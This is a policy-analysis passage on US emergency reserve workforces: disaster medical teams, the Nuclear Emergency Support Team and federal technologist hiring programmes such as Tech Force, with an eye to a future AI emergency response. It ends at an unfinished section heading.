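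| 10 September | The mission ends |

The team reached the airport within two days of activation, even though its members had to arrange their own travel, arrived in Houston over 18 hours, and were held up for nearly two hours by a manager in Baton Rouge. The team wrote that the system was built to respond 48 to 72 hours after an event, and the team arrived roughly on that schedule. But New Orleans needed help sooner, and once there, the team could do much less than its training allowed.

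The clinic at the airport lacked ventilators and essential drugs. Managers left urgent requests unfilled for four days and insisted on faxed forms, although the teams had no fax machine. The management team had two people instead of the usual 24 or more. Food also ran short, and the Air Force and the Forest Service eventually brought supplies. At the Superdome stadium, one team at a time cared for tens of thousands of evacuees. On 1 September, after someone shot a National Guard officer and robbed a doctor, officials ordered the team to leave. It abandoned nearly half a million dollars' worth of equipment, and another team took the team's place the next day.

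Most of this comes from a review by Democratic staff, who were criticising a Republican administration. FEMA rejected the findings. Its spokeswoman, quoted by EMS1, a news site for ambulance workers, said that about 6,000 doctors and nurses, mostly volunteers, had treated some 160,000 people under difficult conditions. Both accounts can be true, because the number treated doesn't show how long patients waited or what treatment they went without. Hall (2006) separately reported in USA Today that the ten teams at the airport were short of basic life-saving equipment and medicine.

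The staff's description of the decline is better supported than their explanation for it. They blamed much of it on the 2003 move, but Speers and colleagues had already found teams in 2002 that had waited up to eight years for replacement supplies. A California team had used up or lost much of its equipment after the 1994 Northridge earthquake and still had less than half of what it needed. The move probably made an old problem worse. Congress later returned the system to HHS.

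### The 2020 audit

The system was short of people again during the 2017 hurricanes. HHS sent more than 4,800 federal staff, some of them full-time employees, according to Government Executive's *HHS Lacked Adequate Staffing in 2017 Hurricane Responses, Watchdog Finds* (2019). It still had to rely on the Department of Defense for medical care. In the Virgin Islands, HHS's liaison officials changed so often that it took longer to find patients' medical information.

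Congress then asked GAO to examine HHS's capacity for large emergencies. GAO found that in 2018 HHS had set a target of 6,290 members by multiplying the number of existing teams of each type by the number of positions on each. For example, 57 Disaster Medical Assistance Teams with 85 positions each accounted for 4,845 members. Officials could not explain in detail why a team needed 85 positions, except to say that some members would be unavailable. Since each team deploys 35 people, having 85 positions implies that about 41% of members (35/85) can deploy at any one time.

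The target was therefore the number of people needed to fill every position on the teams HHS already had. HHS had not estimated how many members it would need for several disasters at once or for a national epidemic. It had not considered whether children, elderly people and others with particular needs would require different specialists. It also had not accounted for the Public Health Service Commissioned Corps, whose uniformed officers work full time for federal agencies. That corps had 2,127 dentists, doctors, nurses and other health officers available to care for patients in an emergency. Mary Denigan-Macauley, the GAO director who signed the audit report, said the skills of the workforce mattered more than its size.

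Enrolment was 3,667, or 58% of the target. The medical teams had 2,703 members, about 47 per team. If only 41% could go, a typical team would have sent about 19 people, little more than half a field unit. HHS could still have combined teams, as it often did.

Hiring was slow even when the law made it easier. Under the special hiring power that Congress granted after the 2017 hurricanes, 1,447 people accepted offers. In March 2020, 163 of them were still waiting to start, some more than 16 months after their offers. HHS also appointed the recruits for two years at a time, which meant more paperwork when their terms ended. ASPR and the HHS hiring office each told GAO that the other had chosen the two-year term.

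GAO also found that members had to take seven online courses on emergency work before they could deploy, but had to take most of them only once in their career. Officials considered training in person more useful but could not afford much of it. In fiscal year 2019, they offered the basic hands-on course for medical teams six times, with room for 42 people in each. That made 252 places for 2,703 members, or about one place for every eleven members. A planned exercise in mobilising a whole team at short notice did not take place.

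Officials had little idea whether the courses worked. Their optional four-question survey of members did not ask about the quality of the training. GAO pointed to the online course on putting on and taking off protective equipment, where officials would discover failures only after members had exposed themselves to infection. HHS objected that GAO had not supported this concern with examples. GAO, which had not shown that any member had come to harm, replied that the risk existed because nobody was collecting the information that could rule it out.

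### COVID-19 and the same nurse in two places

The pandemic began while GAO was finishing its audit. By 27 March 2020, HHS had deployed about 1,200 members, roughly a third of the system. Some helped move possibly infected passengers to quarantine sites from two cruise ships, the Diamond Princess in Japan and the Grand Princess in California. Others may have worked in hospitals, but GAO did not break down the total.

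HHS told GAO that it had left the system out of its pandemic plans on purpose. A pandemic was outside the system's main task, it said, because members should be helping through their civilian jobs. This is the problem of double counting, and an example shows how quickly it grows. Suppose that the 2,703 medical team members in 2019 were spread evenly over the ten federal regions, that 41% could go on a given day, and that nobody left a region that was itself short of clinicians. The number of teams HHS could send would be:

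teams = members × share able to go × (1 − share living in affected regions) ÷ 35

| Regions short of clinicians | Members free to leave | Full teams of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,110 | 31 |
| One of ten | about 1,000 | 28 |
| Five of ten | about 560 | 15 |
| All ten | 0 | 0 |

A hurricane in one region makes only three of the reserve's teams unavailable, so the design suits hurricanes. An epidemic that strains half the country halves the available reserve while increasing the need for it. Any reserve whose members do similar work at home, including volunteer cyber units, would have the same problem.

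The bottom row underestimates how many people will come, since HHS did send 1,200. It shows how many could leave without creating a shortage at home. If three quarters of the 1,200 had left hospitals that needed them, the country would have gained only 300 clinicians. The true proportion is unknown. Moving the other 900 could still have been worthwhile if the virus reached their regions later, since a nurse can do more good in an overwhelmed hospital than in one weeks away from its peak. But HHS would have to send them home in time, which two-week deployments make easier.

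In a planning exercise in August 2002, officials responded to an imaginary smallpox outbreak that began on a ship off Miami. They normally avoided using local teams, whose members would be busy at home, but they chose three full teams from Florida because these were close. Speers and colleagues pointed out that speed had little value there because the vaccine the teams were supposed to give had not arrived.

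Some members had also been counted twice inside the system. HHS advertised four teams for chemical, biological and radiological attacks as separate from the ordinary medical teams, although they shared members. Two of the four, in California and Colorado, did not have enough people to staff both at once. Under the U.S. Code, agreements with people who have also promised their services to another emergency body must address which promise takes priority. This settles conflicts between the two bodies but does not increase the number of staff available.

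Deploying Commissioned Corps officers takes fewer staff from local hospitals because most officers work for federal agencies. During the pandemic they screened travellers at airports and cared for patients in nursing facilities and field hospitals. But ASPR was not confident that they could deploy quickly, and their own agencies may also need them in an epidemic. Retired clinicians and people in research or administrative posts would be another source of staff if they kept their skills up.

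### A smaller target and a hiring stop

ASPR told GAO in February 2023 that 6,290 members were enough for two large catastrophes. That September it cut the target by 27%, to 4,575, after studying ten years of deployments and planning for two consecutive hurricanes. It also took into account its difficulty hiring members and its limited funding. The new target thus partly reflects what ASPR expected to achieve, and a plan for two hurricanes is a poor guide to how many members an epidemic in every state would require.

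Enrolment was 3,569 in March 2026, 98 fewer than in December 2019, but it rose from 58% to 78% of the target because the target was lowered. In May 2026, ASPR officials told GAO that they still needed 4,575 members but had stopped hiring because funds were limited, and would concentrate on keeping current members trained and ready to deploy. If members stay ten years on average, a reserve of this size loses about 360 people a year, so a long hiring stop would soon undo any gains from training the remaining members better.

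Funding for training is also uncertain. ASPR trained more than 1,400 members at its first in-person training summit in August 2022. But in December 2023 officials said they expected no funds for further in-person sessions and had for several years been able to pay for training only with supplemental money from Congress. The online courses now include a required evaluation. GAO considers four of its five recommendations complete, and the one on filling the staffing gap remains open.

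### Checking teams before they travel

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, foreign medical teams arrived with very different skills and equipment, and the local authorities had no easy way to tell which were competent. In response, the World Health Organization (WHO) published minimum standards in 2013 that sort teams by what they can do. A Type 1 team treats outpatients, at least 100 a day if it works from a fixed site. A Type 2 team must also have at least 20 inpatient beds and be able to perform seven major or 15 minor operations a day. Type 3 teams provide more complex surgery and intensive care.

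A team seeking WHO classification first prepares with an experienced mentor. WHO and outside experts then visit the team and check its staff, equipment, supplies and procedures against the standard for its type. WHO lists the teams that pass, and they must repeat the process after five years. The affected country still decides which teams to admit, but its officials can ask for a specific kind of team and know roughly what will arrive.

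The American system has also used standard team types and equipment lists, but in 2002 the office that managed the teams kept the records and decided who was ready. An outside inspection would probably have found the missing ventilators and incomplete supplies before Katrina, but it would not have forced FEMA to send the equipment by air. WHO's system does not protect against double counting, because a certificate does not show that a team's nurses will be free when they are called up. An inspector could test for that by asking each member's hospital how many staff it would release during an epidemic and adding up the answers across all the teams.

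## The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) is the US government's emergency force of nuclear weapons scientists, engineers and technicians. Its members can search a city for a hidden nuclear bomb, work out its design and help disable it. They also measure radiation after accidents. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, manages the team.

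Most members have other jobs, as the doctors and nurses on the disaster medical teams do. But they generally work at national laboratories funded by the Energy Department, which also calls them up for emergencies.

### The Boston letter

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a chosen spot. Officials told William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, to assemble a search team, according to *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009), a history based on declassified documents. The scientists got as far as an air base in Rome, New York. According to the National Security Archive's *Mighty Derringer* (2012), a collection of documents on a later exercise, the crisis ended before they reached Boston, because nobody collected the ransom, which was made up of fake banknotes.

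The rushed response persuaded senior officials that they needed a permanent team. On 18 November 1974, Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, made the commission's Nevada office responsible for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and answering bomb threats. Hruby (2024), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*, instead said that President Ford established the team by amending the Atomic Energy Act. Whatever the law contributed, the commission already paid the scientists, which probably explains how it could start the team with a memo six months after the letter.

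The team was secret until 1977, when officials concluded that it could not work with local police and mayors while denying that it existed. It soon moved to the new Energy Department and absorbed older units that dealt with weapons accidents and radioactive spills. By the late 1990s its name covered a collection of specialised teams, Richelson found, and in 2002 the government changed "Search" to "Support" in the title. NNSA (2024) counts more than 20 units and programmes under the name today. NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* describes their work, and these five show the range:

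| Unit | What its members do |
|---|---|
| National Search Team | Look for hidden nuclear devices with radiation detectors |
| Joint Technical Operations Team | Help the FBI and the military assess and disable a device |
| Aerial Measuring System | Map radiation from aircraft |
| National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center | Predict where the wind will carry radioactive material |
| Radiological Assistance Program | Advise local responders on radiation, from bases at 12 national laboratories |

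The team's current size is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of it could be deployed. In 1996 it could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to one site. A 2002 article in Time, quoted in SourceWatch's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team*, put the total at about 300 scientists and technicians. The two figures may count different groups, so they do not show that the team halved.

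### Weapons scientists on call

In the 1990s, members worked in weapons design, nuclear test measurement, radiation safety and information technology. Many members still volunteer for the team while holding similar jobs. NNSA gives the example of a physical scientist at the department's Los Alamos office who is also on call for the Radiological Assistance Program.

This arrangement eases the shortage of practice that held back FEMA's trainees. A nuclear scientist would wait far longer for a real terrorist bomb, but one who works on American weapons all year keeps much of the necessary knowledge current. NEST has to use training and exercises to teach the skills that the regular job doesn't, such as searching a hotel in protective clothing or working beside an FBI assault team.

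The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), the order that has governed the team since August, deals with most of the steps that slow other reserves:

- Each participating laboratory must find, train and maintain its own responders and equipment, and the contractors that supply them must be able to reach them at any hour.
- Responders need medical approval and, if they may handle weapons information, a Q clearance, the Energy Department's permission to see nuclear weapons secrets. Those who may go abroad also need a valid passport and current immunisations.
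- Managers should recognise team service in performance reviews.
- Injuries and security lapses during a NEST operation should not count against a laboratory's yearly assessment.
- Members should keep working through a government shutdown where possible.

The last three points give managers fewer reasons to refuse to release a responder. Many responders are contractors' employees rather than civil servants, so the department binds them through its contracts with their employers.

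Double counting is also less of a problem than it is for disaster medical teams, because a weapons laboratory has little extra need for its designers during a bomb threat in another city. An accident at the laboratory itself would be an exception. The team can still run short of people, in which case the order gives domestic emergencies priority over requests from abroad.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in that most of the people who understand the most capable models work for private companies. A government could not form a similar team just by putting people it already pays on call, and a company that lent it experts might own the system causing the emergency.

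### Who sends them and who is in charge

The NEST Director approves the alert, activation and deployment of the team, and can delegate that power in writing. The director may also deviate from the department's rules when lives are at risk, as long as a written explanation follows within 24 hours. The Deputy Secretary of Energy settles any unresolved disputes.

The FBI leads the overall response in the United States and the State Department leads it abroad, according to NNSA. A senior Energy Department official travels with NEST's advisers to coordinate with the lead agency. NEST's members stay under their own director's command while they support the FBI. Because the FBI leads, its commander decides when to storm a building, and the scientists advise on what might happen to the bomb inside.

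Laboratory scientists also help remotely through a service called Triage, interpreting readings that police and other responders send from portable radiation detectors. NNSA (2008) reported that they typically began an analysis in 10 minutes and gave an answer in 30 to 60 minutes. NNSA also helps train and equip FBI teams in American cities to deal with nuclear devices themselves, so that the response depends less on how quickly the scientists can fly in.

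### Judging the threats

Between 1974 and 1996 the team assessed more than 100 threats and incidents but deployed for only about a dozen, or roughly one every two years. Its main work was deciding when not to deploy, which *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985) counts among the "thorniest problems" of nuclear extortion.

A group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory coordinated the assessments. Weapons scientists considered whether the device described in the letter or sketch could work. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, studied the wording for clues about the writer.

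The team also responded to hoaxes. On 4 November 1975 the chairman of the Union Oil company received a letter signed "Fision", whose sender claimed to have hidden a 20-kiloton bomb, slightly more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, on company property around Los Angeles. By dawn on 6 November the government had assembled 30 bomb experts, security agents and scientists, according to Scott Denman's account of the case. They searched Union Oil's sites and found nothing, and the sender went to prison. But in 1979 a worker at a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, took low-enriched uranium and demanded payment for it. Such uranium cannot fuel a bomb, but the case showed that the sender of a threatening letter might have nuclear material.

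The team's record on hoaxes is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If one threat in a thousand were real, the chance that 100 threats included no real one would be 0.999^100, or about 90%, so an official who dismissed every threat would have had a 90% chance of a perfect record. The record does show that the team deployed rarely, which saved money and probably prevented some public alarm. Its ability to recognise a real bomb threat needs a different test, such as mixing realistic fake letters with ordinary ones. In a 1986 exercise, scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos examined the same invented threat and disagreed about whether it was technically credible, which suggests that recognising a real one would be hard.

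### The search for Cosmos 954

NEST's best-documented real deployment was in response to a falling Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, rather than terrorism. The satellite carried a small nuclear reactor, and after its launch in September 1977, North American air defence trackers noticed that it was slipping out of orbit. The United States mobilised NEST in early January 1978, and Canada activated its own nuclear accident team on 20 January, according to Operational Histories' *Operation Morning Light*.

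The satellite broke up over north-west Canada in the early hours of 24 January. *The Search for COSMOS-954* records that President Carter offered help to Prime Minister Trudeau and that about 120 NEST scientists and technicians landed in Edmonton that evening. By 28 January members were in Yellowknife, much nearer the debris. Canada's defence department led the search. The documents in Richelson's history put the largest deployment before 1996 at 45 people, which evidently leaves out Canada.

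The team responded quickly in large part because it had warning. The Department of Energy reports that members were ready to leave at two hours' notice, but they had been on alert for weeks and knew what they would be looking for. They might have neither advantage in responding to a terrorist bomb.

Aircraft with radiation detectors flew over a strip about 500 miles long, and ground crews then searched with hand-held instruments. They collected about 100 radioactive objects, from particles to large pipes. The most intense gave off 200 roentgens an hour, enough to kill someone who stayed close to it for a few hours. The Government of Canada's *Operation Morning Light* explains that Canada also had suitable equipment because its geological survey had been developing airborne detectors to map minerals. Like the laboratories' weapons work, this ordinary work proved useful in an emergency.

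The search took about eight months and cost Canada nearly $14 million, according to Power and Keeling's *Cleaning up Cosmos* (2018). The Energy Department's fact sheet states that it recovered more than 90% of the reactor's radioactive material, while The National Interest's *Operation Morning Light* reports that it recovered 10% of the satellite. These figures measure different things, but the higher one is hard to believe because the same fact sheet states that nobody could collect the microscopic particles from the reactor core. American and Canadian experts judged the health risk from what remained to be minimal. The searchers found many of the pieces most likely to hurt someone.

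### Exercises in place of emergencies

NEST has never had to disable a terrorist's nuclear bomb in an American city, so the best evidence on that task comes from exercises. In December 1986, an exercise called Mighty Derringer tested the team against imaginary terrorists with two bombs, one in a fictional country and the other in Indianapolis. More than 400 people took part in Indiana and about 450 at the nuclear test site in Nevada. Soldiers and scientists recovered the first bomb. The controllers then simulated the second bomb destroying 20 square blocks of Indianapolis, so that agencies could practise dealing with the aftermath.

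*"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS* (Chambers, 1986) is a frank account of the American half by the physicist who had assembled the Boston team and now supervised the exercise site. Secure communications broke down at first, and slow encrypted fax machines created a backlog. The scientists were unsure how to tell whether the second bomb was identical to the first, which mattered because they were relying on what had worked on the first. The agencies had not settled their roles and procedures for the period after the FBI's assault, including how to withdraw the assault team, secure the perimeter and clear a path to the bomb. The handover to a new lead agency after the explosion went smoothly, but Chambers credited "good will" more than good procedures.

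Among other reviewers, L. J. Wolfson, a Navy bomb disposal expert, thought that the number of people involved had slowed the whole operation. Jessen (1987), writing from Livermore in *Mighty Derringer Critique*, found that the team's new command structure had worked far better than most people expected. Both can be true, since a team can be well organised and still too big for the job.

Exercises also need outside review, because a favourable report from a team's own managers is weak evidence until someone outside the team has checked it. In October 1994, hundreds of scientists, some with radiation detectors hidden in briefcases, took part in an exercise in New Orleans called Mirage Gold. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* reported that they found a simulated bomb at a nearby naval base after three days. The Nevada office that managed NEST produced a favourable report. Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the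 senior Energy Department official directly responsible for the team, questioned the integrity of both the exercise and the team's leaders, and asked for a full review. A panel led by a former Livermore official then examined the team's management, readiness and training, and later exercises incorporated changes.

Scheduled exercises also provide little evidence of mobilisation time. In Mighty Derringer, NEST's advance party was ready early but had to wait for the hour agreed with the Indianapolis FBI. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999) argued for no-notice exercises because they test how fast federal teams can respond and could reveal faults in how agencies recall and dispatch people.

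The team gets more frequent practice from public events and small radiation incidents. The Radiological Assistance Program was deploying almost every week in 2024, according to Hruby. NNSA's *NEST* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, members looked for radioactive material around World Cup matches in 11 American cities and at several large events in Washington. This work keeps detectors, travel arrangements and relations with the police in good order, but it does not test whether anyone could disable a bomb.

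The August 2026 order requires laboratories to help draw lessons from exercises, and requires the department to "develop, maintain, and publish" objective measures of the team's performance. The most useful measures would be how quickly the first qualified scientist starts work after an unannounced call, and how often the assessors recognise a realistic threat.

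## Technologists hired into the United States government, from HealthCare.gov to Tech Force

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most American states buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It opened on 1 October 2013 and broke down within hours. Only six people enrolled that day, according to official notes that a congressional committee later released. The government had paid dozens of contractors to build the site, but it had too little technical expertise among its own employees to find out why the site was failing and decide what the contractors should fix first.

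### How a small team repaired the site

In the second half of October, Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, brought in a handful of engineers from private companies, including Mikey Dickerson, who kept large services running at Google. Jeffrey Zients, a former acting budget director, took charge of the repair and promised on 25 October that the site would work smoothly for most users by the end of November.

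Government rules did not allow the engineers to volunteer. According to the journalist Steven Brill's 2014 account in Time magazine, they joined the payroll of QSSI, one of the site's contractors, as hourly workers. This let them start legally without going through federal hiring.

Their first technical step was a dashboard showing where pages were slow or failing, because nobody on the project had been able to see how the whole site was performing. They then had the site keep frequently used information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so it no longer had to query its main database on every visit. Over the following weeks, the contractors added computing capacity and fixed more than 400 software faults.

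The management changed as well. QSSI became general contractor, a job that the government's health insurance agency had been trying to do itself. Dickerson ran short daily meetings where the people who knew most about a fault did the talking, whatever their rank, and where nobody was allowed to argue about blame. The Department of Health and Human Services published these figures at the time:

| Measure | Before | After |
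|---|---|---|
| Average response time | About 8 seconds in late October | Under 1 second by the end of November |
| Error rate | About 6% | Under 1% |
| Share of the time the site was running | About 43% in early November | About 95% at the end of November |
| People choosing a plan on the federal site | About 27,000 in October | More than 975,000 in December |

The enrolment figures overstate the effect of the repair. December would have been busy anyway, because anyone who wanted insurance from 1 January had to choose a plan by late that month. Response times and error rates are better evidence, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the outsiders and how much from the contractors, who did most of the coding. By the end of the first enrolment period in April 2014, about 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal site.

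### The units that followed

To keep people like these within reach, the White House created the US Digital Service in August 2014, with Dickerson as its first head. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings and purchasing, had opened another technology unit, 18F, that March. 18F grew out of an existing fellowship programme, so it was not purely a product of the rescue. The GSA also ran the US Digital Corps, which began in August 2021.

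| Unit | Work | Size | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Sent experienced technologists to fix important public services | Over 200 staff in April 2024 | Two years, usually renewable for two more |
| 18F | Built software and advised agencies, which paid for its time | More than 100 staff at its height | Up to four years |
| US Digital Corps | Placed early-career technologists in agencies | 70 fellows in the 2024 class | Two years, leading to a permanent job |

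The Digital Service and 18F hired mainly through the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs that the government can fill without the usual competitive procedures. This let them interview engineers, pick the ones they wanted and offer them temporary posts. In the Digital Corps, by contrast, GSA formally employed the fellows and lent them to other agencies for the length of the fellowship, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI.

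The Digital Service was the closest of the three to a standing corps, because its staff moved between agencies' problems. It also supplied the technologists who helped four states with renewals for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Besides the rise in automated renewals, MeriTalk reports that refusals for procedural reasons, such as missing paperwork, fell by 8.3 percentage points relative to other states. Because only four states received this help, these estimates could partly reflect other differences between them and the rest.

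### The AI Talent Surge

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge" as part of his executive order on AI. In the first five months, agencies hired more than 150 people directly, and the government's technology fellowships and the Digital Service hired 22 more, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). After a year the total was about 250, according to LawAI.

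Lack of interest did not limit hiring. Applications to the technology programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order. The Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant AI skills. It had hired one person for an AI role by the end of March 2024, and seven more by August. Agencies reported needing over 350 more people than they planned to hire.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had given agencies faster ways to hire. One was direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the rating and ranking of candidates. Another allowed temporary excepted-service appointments of up to four years. But only about 30% of the job announcements for these roles used direct hire in the first five months, so agencies evidently did not fully use the authority they had.

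The total of 250 also includes lawyers, programme managers and recruiters, because the government counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles. Only some of the 250 could have tested a model or investigated an AI system that had gone wrong. Agencies reported their own numbers.

### What the government lost in 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, which housed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting organisation that Elon Musk led. Many of the old staff resigned or lost their jobs within months. About 50 staff still worked there on modernisation and technology projects that December, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). If that figure is comparable with the 200 of April 2024, the unit had lost about three quarters of its staff.

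GSA closed 18F in March 2025, after Musk posted that the group was "deleted". The Defense Digital Service, a similar unit in the Pentagon, closed after mass resignations, and the Social Security Administration shut its technology-focused Office of Transformation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had lost over 2,000 technology workers by June.

Nearly 20,000 IT workers left the federal government under the Trump administration. Counting new hires, the net loss was about 16,700 by June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Most of those people ran ordinary systems and would never have gone to a crisis elsewhere, so the total is a poor measure of lost emergency capacity. The cuts to the Digital Service probably mattered more, because its staff were used to taking on other agencies' failing projects and getting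 cooperation from people who did not work for them.

DOGE's temporary organisation was due to dissolve on 4 July 2026, but the renamed Digital Service continues under an acting administrator, Amy Gleason. She said in June that it was working at a dozen agencies and still recruiting technologists for short tours. Some of the projects she listed as achievements had begun before the Trump administration, and the administration had ended another of them, the free online tax filing service Direct File.

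There seems to be no official count of how many of the AI Talent Surge's recruits stayed. As recent hires, many were on probation or in temporary posts in February 2025, when the administration began dismissing probationary workers. According to MeriTalk, an IRS research group told GAO that 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time had left in 2025. At that point the IRS had 126 uses of AI in operation or development and no plan for filling its skills gaps. Some of the 63 may have joined long before the surge.

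The Digital Corps is a more encouraging case. It had planned to hire 52 fellows for AI-related roles in the summer of 2024, and its largest class so far graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). So at least some of the surge's younger recruits seem to have stayed the full two years. But as of May 2026, the corps had not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office.

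### Tech Force

OPM announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025, less than a year after the Digital Service became DOGE. It aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies. OPM said they would modernise the government's technology. Scott Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, initially hoped to reach that number by the end of March 2026.

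In a central selection process, applicants take a technical test, OPM reviews their résumés, and those who remain have interviews. OPM puts the names of those who pass on a "shared certificate", a list from which any participating agency can hire without running its own competition. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* reported in March that just under 10,000 of the 35,000 people who had expressed interest had applied.

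A shared certificate is only a roster, and the people on it may take other jobs while they wait. It is therefore important to count separately the people on a list, the people hired on paper, and the people at work.

| Date in 2026 | On shared lists | Hired | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 554 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mid-April | 717 | Some offers made | None confirmed |
| Late May | Not reported | 180 to 200 | About 10 |
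| June | 911 | Not reported | About 60 |
| Mid-November | Not reported | Not reported | About 500 |

The lists grew quickly. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* gave the totals for the first three. On 2 June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 911 Tech Force candidates were available: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. He urged agencies not to start new recruitment when a suitable list already existed.

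Jobs filled much more slowly. In April, the Treasury's chief information officer posted that he had "already recruited over 100 people", but it was unclear whether he meant offers or people who had started. In late May, more than five months after the announcement, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported 180 to 200 hires but only 10 people at work. That is longer than the 101-day federal hiring average, even though Tech Force used a faster hiring authority.

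Hiring had improved a great deal by November, when Kupor told a conference that the programme had "just about 500 engineers" who had started and were working for agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) gives the same figure. It is a round number from the official responsible for the programme, and an audited count could differ. If it is right, about 85 people a month started between late May and mid-November, compared with about 21 a month for the AI Talent Surge.

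The programme is behind one target but roughly on schedule for another. It has half the 1,000 people it wanted by March. But according to OPM, Kupor also told a House subcommittee that the plan was to bring in 1,000 early-career technologists "over two years", and 500 after eleven months is about on that schedule. The recruits replace only about 3% of the net loss in IT staff, though they probably include a higher share of people who know current AI tools.

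### Why the faster hiring authority did not save more time

The legal basis for Tech Force is "Schedule A(r)", a part of the excepted service that covers fellowships and exchange programmes. *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), the Department of Commerce's instructions to its personnel offices, sets out the terms. Agencies do not have to give public notice of the jobs, although OPM advertises them. Appointments last up to two years and can be extended to four in total, with no right to a permanent job afterwards.

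The exemption shortens one stage of hiring, choosing among applicants, and leaves the others in place. OPM still gives military veterans the preference that federal rules require. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud software, complained in a LinkedIn post in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and GSA temporarily put him on leave. Agencies also have to find the money for each fellow from their own budgets. Their personnel offices were unused to hiring from central lists, according to Kupor, and some were confused about whether laid-off federal workers had to come first. (Under this authority, they did not.)

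Candidates then go through background checks and onboarding. In late May, the housing department was only just starting background checks on the people it had selected. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, praised the candidates' quality and OPM's screening, and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates.

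Before the first fellows started, LawAI suggested interim security clearances as one remedy for the delay. These let people begin work while the full investigation continues, but agencies use them unevenly. LawAI notes that agencies have cleared some political appointees within days when a senior official treated the case as urgent. If so, part of the delay comes from agencies' priorities rather than the law, and a government could shorten it in a crisis. It would need more investigators to do that for hundreds of people at once.

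In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, an older fellowship, OPM selected finalists and agencies then decided whom to hire. On average, half the finalists in the ten years before the programme ended in 2025 never got a federal job. LawAI attributes this partly to the long hiring process and the $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each person they hired.

### Pay, company partners and conflicts of interest

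Tech Force pays much more than earlier programmes for young technologists. Commerce's instructions set the usual grade at GS-14, near the top of the 15-grade federal scale, and reported salaries run from $150,000 to $200,000. The Digital Corps started its fellows in Washington at GS-9 and $86,000. The higher pay should help the government compete with technology companies, but it may also annoy colleagues, since a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience normally expected at that grade.

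OPM announced 29 company partners at the launch, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and later named nine more. The companies offer training, mentoring and possible jobs after the fellowship. They also nominate some of their own managers, who take unpaid leave to lead Tech Force teams. In May, more than 15 of these managers were in the pipeline and the first was about to start, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

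These managers expect to go back to their companies, and many own shares in them. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their financial interests or those of their outside employer, and section 209 bars anyone other than the government from paying them for their government work. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in instalments over several years. OPM needed to know whether instalments that arrived during government service would count as illegal pay.

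The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that this arrangement is generally lawful. It reasoned that the shares reward earlier work for the company, as long as the company granted them before any talk of government service and does not change the schedule because of that service. Kupor argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that the alternative was unworkable because nearly anyone worth recruiting from industry would have to give up a large part of their pay.

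The opinion is narrower than it appears. OPM asked the lawyers to assume that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company, so the opinion does not address whether agencies will enforce this. It also considers a large, publicly traded company and does not address the complications of shares in start-ups. OpenAI was still privately held when the opinion came out.

Critics have focused on what company employees might do with government data and contracts. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would guard against conflicts of interest and pointed to DOGE's handling of agency data, which had led to several lawsuits. Kupor replied that OPM had worked through the conflict issues.

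The rule that protects against conflicts of interest creates a problem in emergencies. Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools over many steps, caused damage across several federal networks. A Tech Force manager on leave from the company that built the agent might understand it better than anyone else in the government, but section 208 would probably keep that manager off the case. Someone from a rival company might also have to stay out if the investigation could directly affect the rival's share price. The government would be left with the recruits who had no ties to the industry, most of them young. A waiver might help in a particular case, but an agency would want to settle the terms beforehand.

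### Could anyone send them to a crisis?

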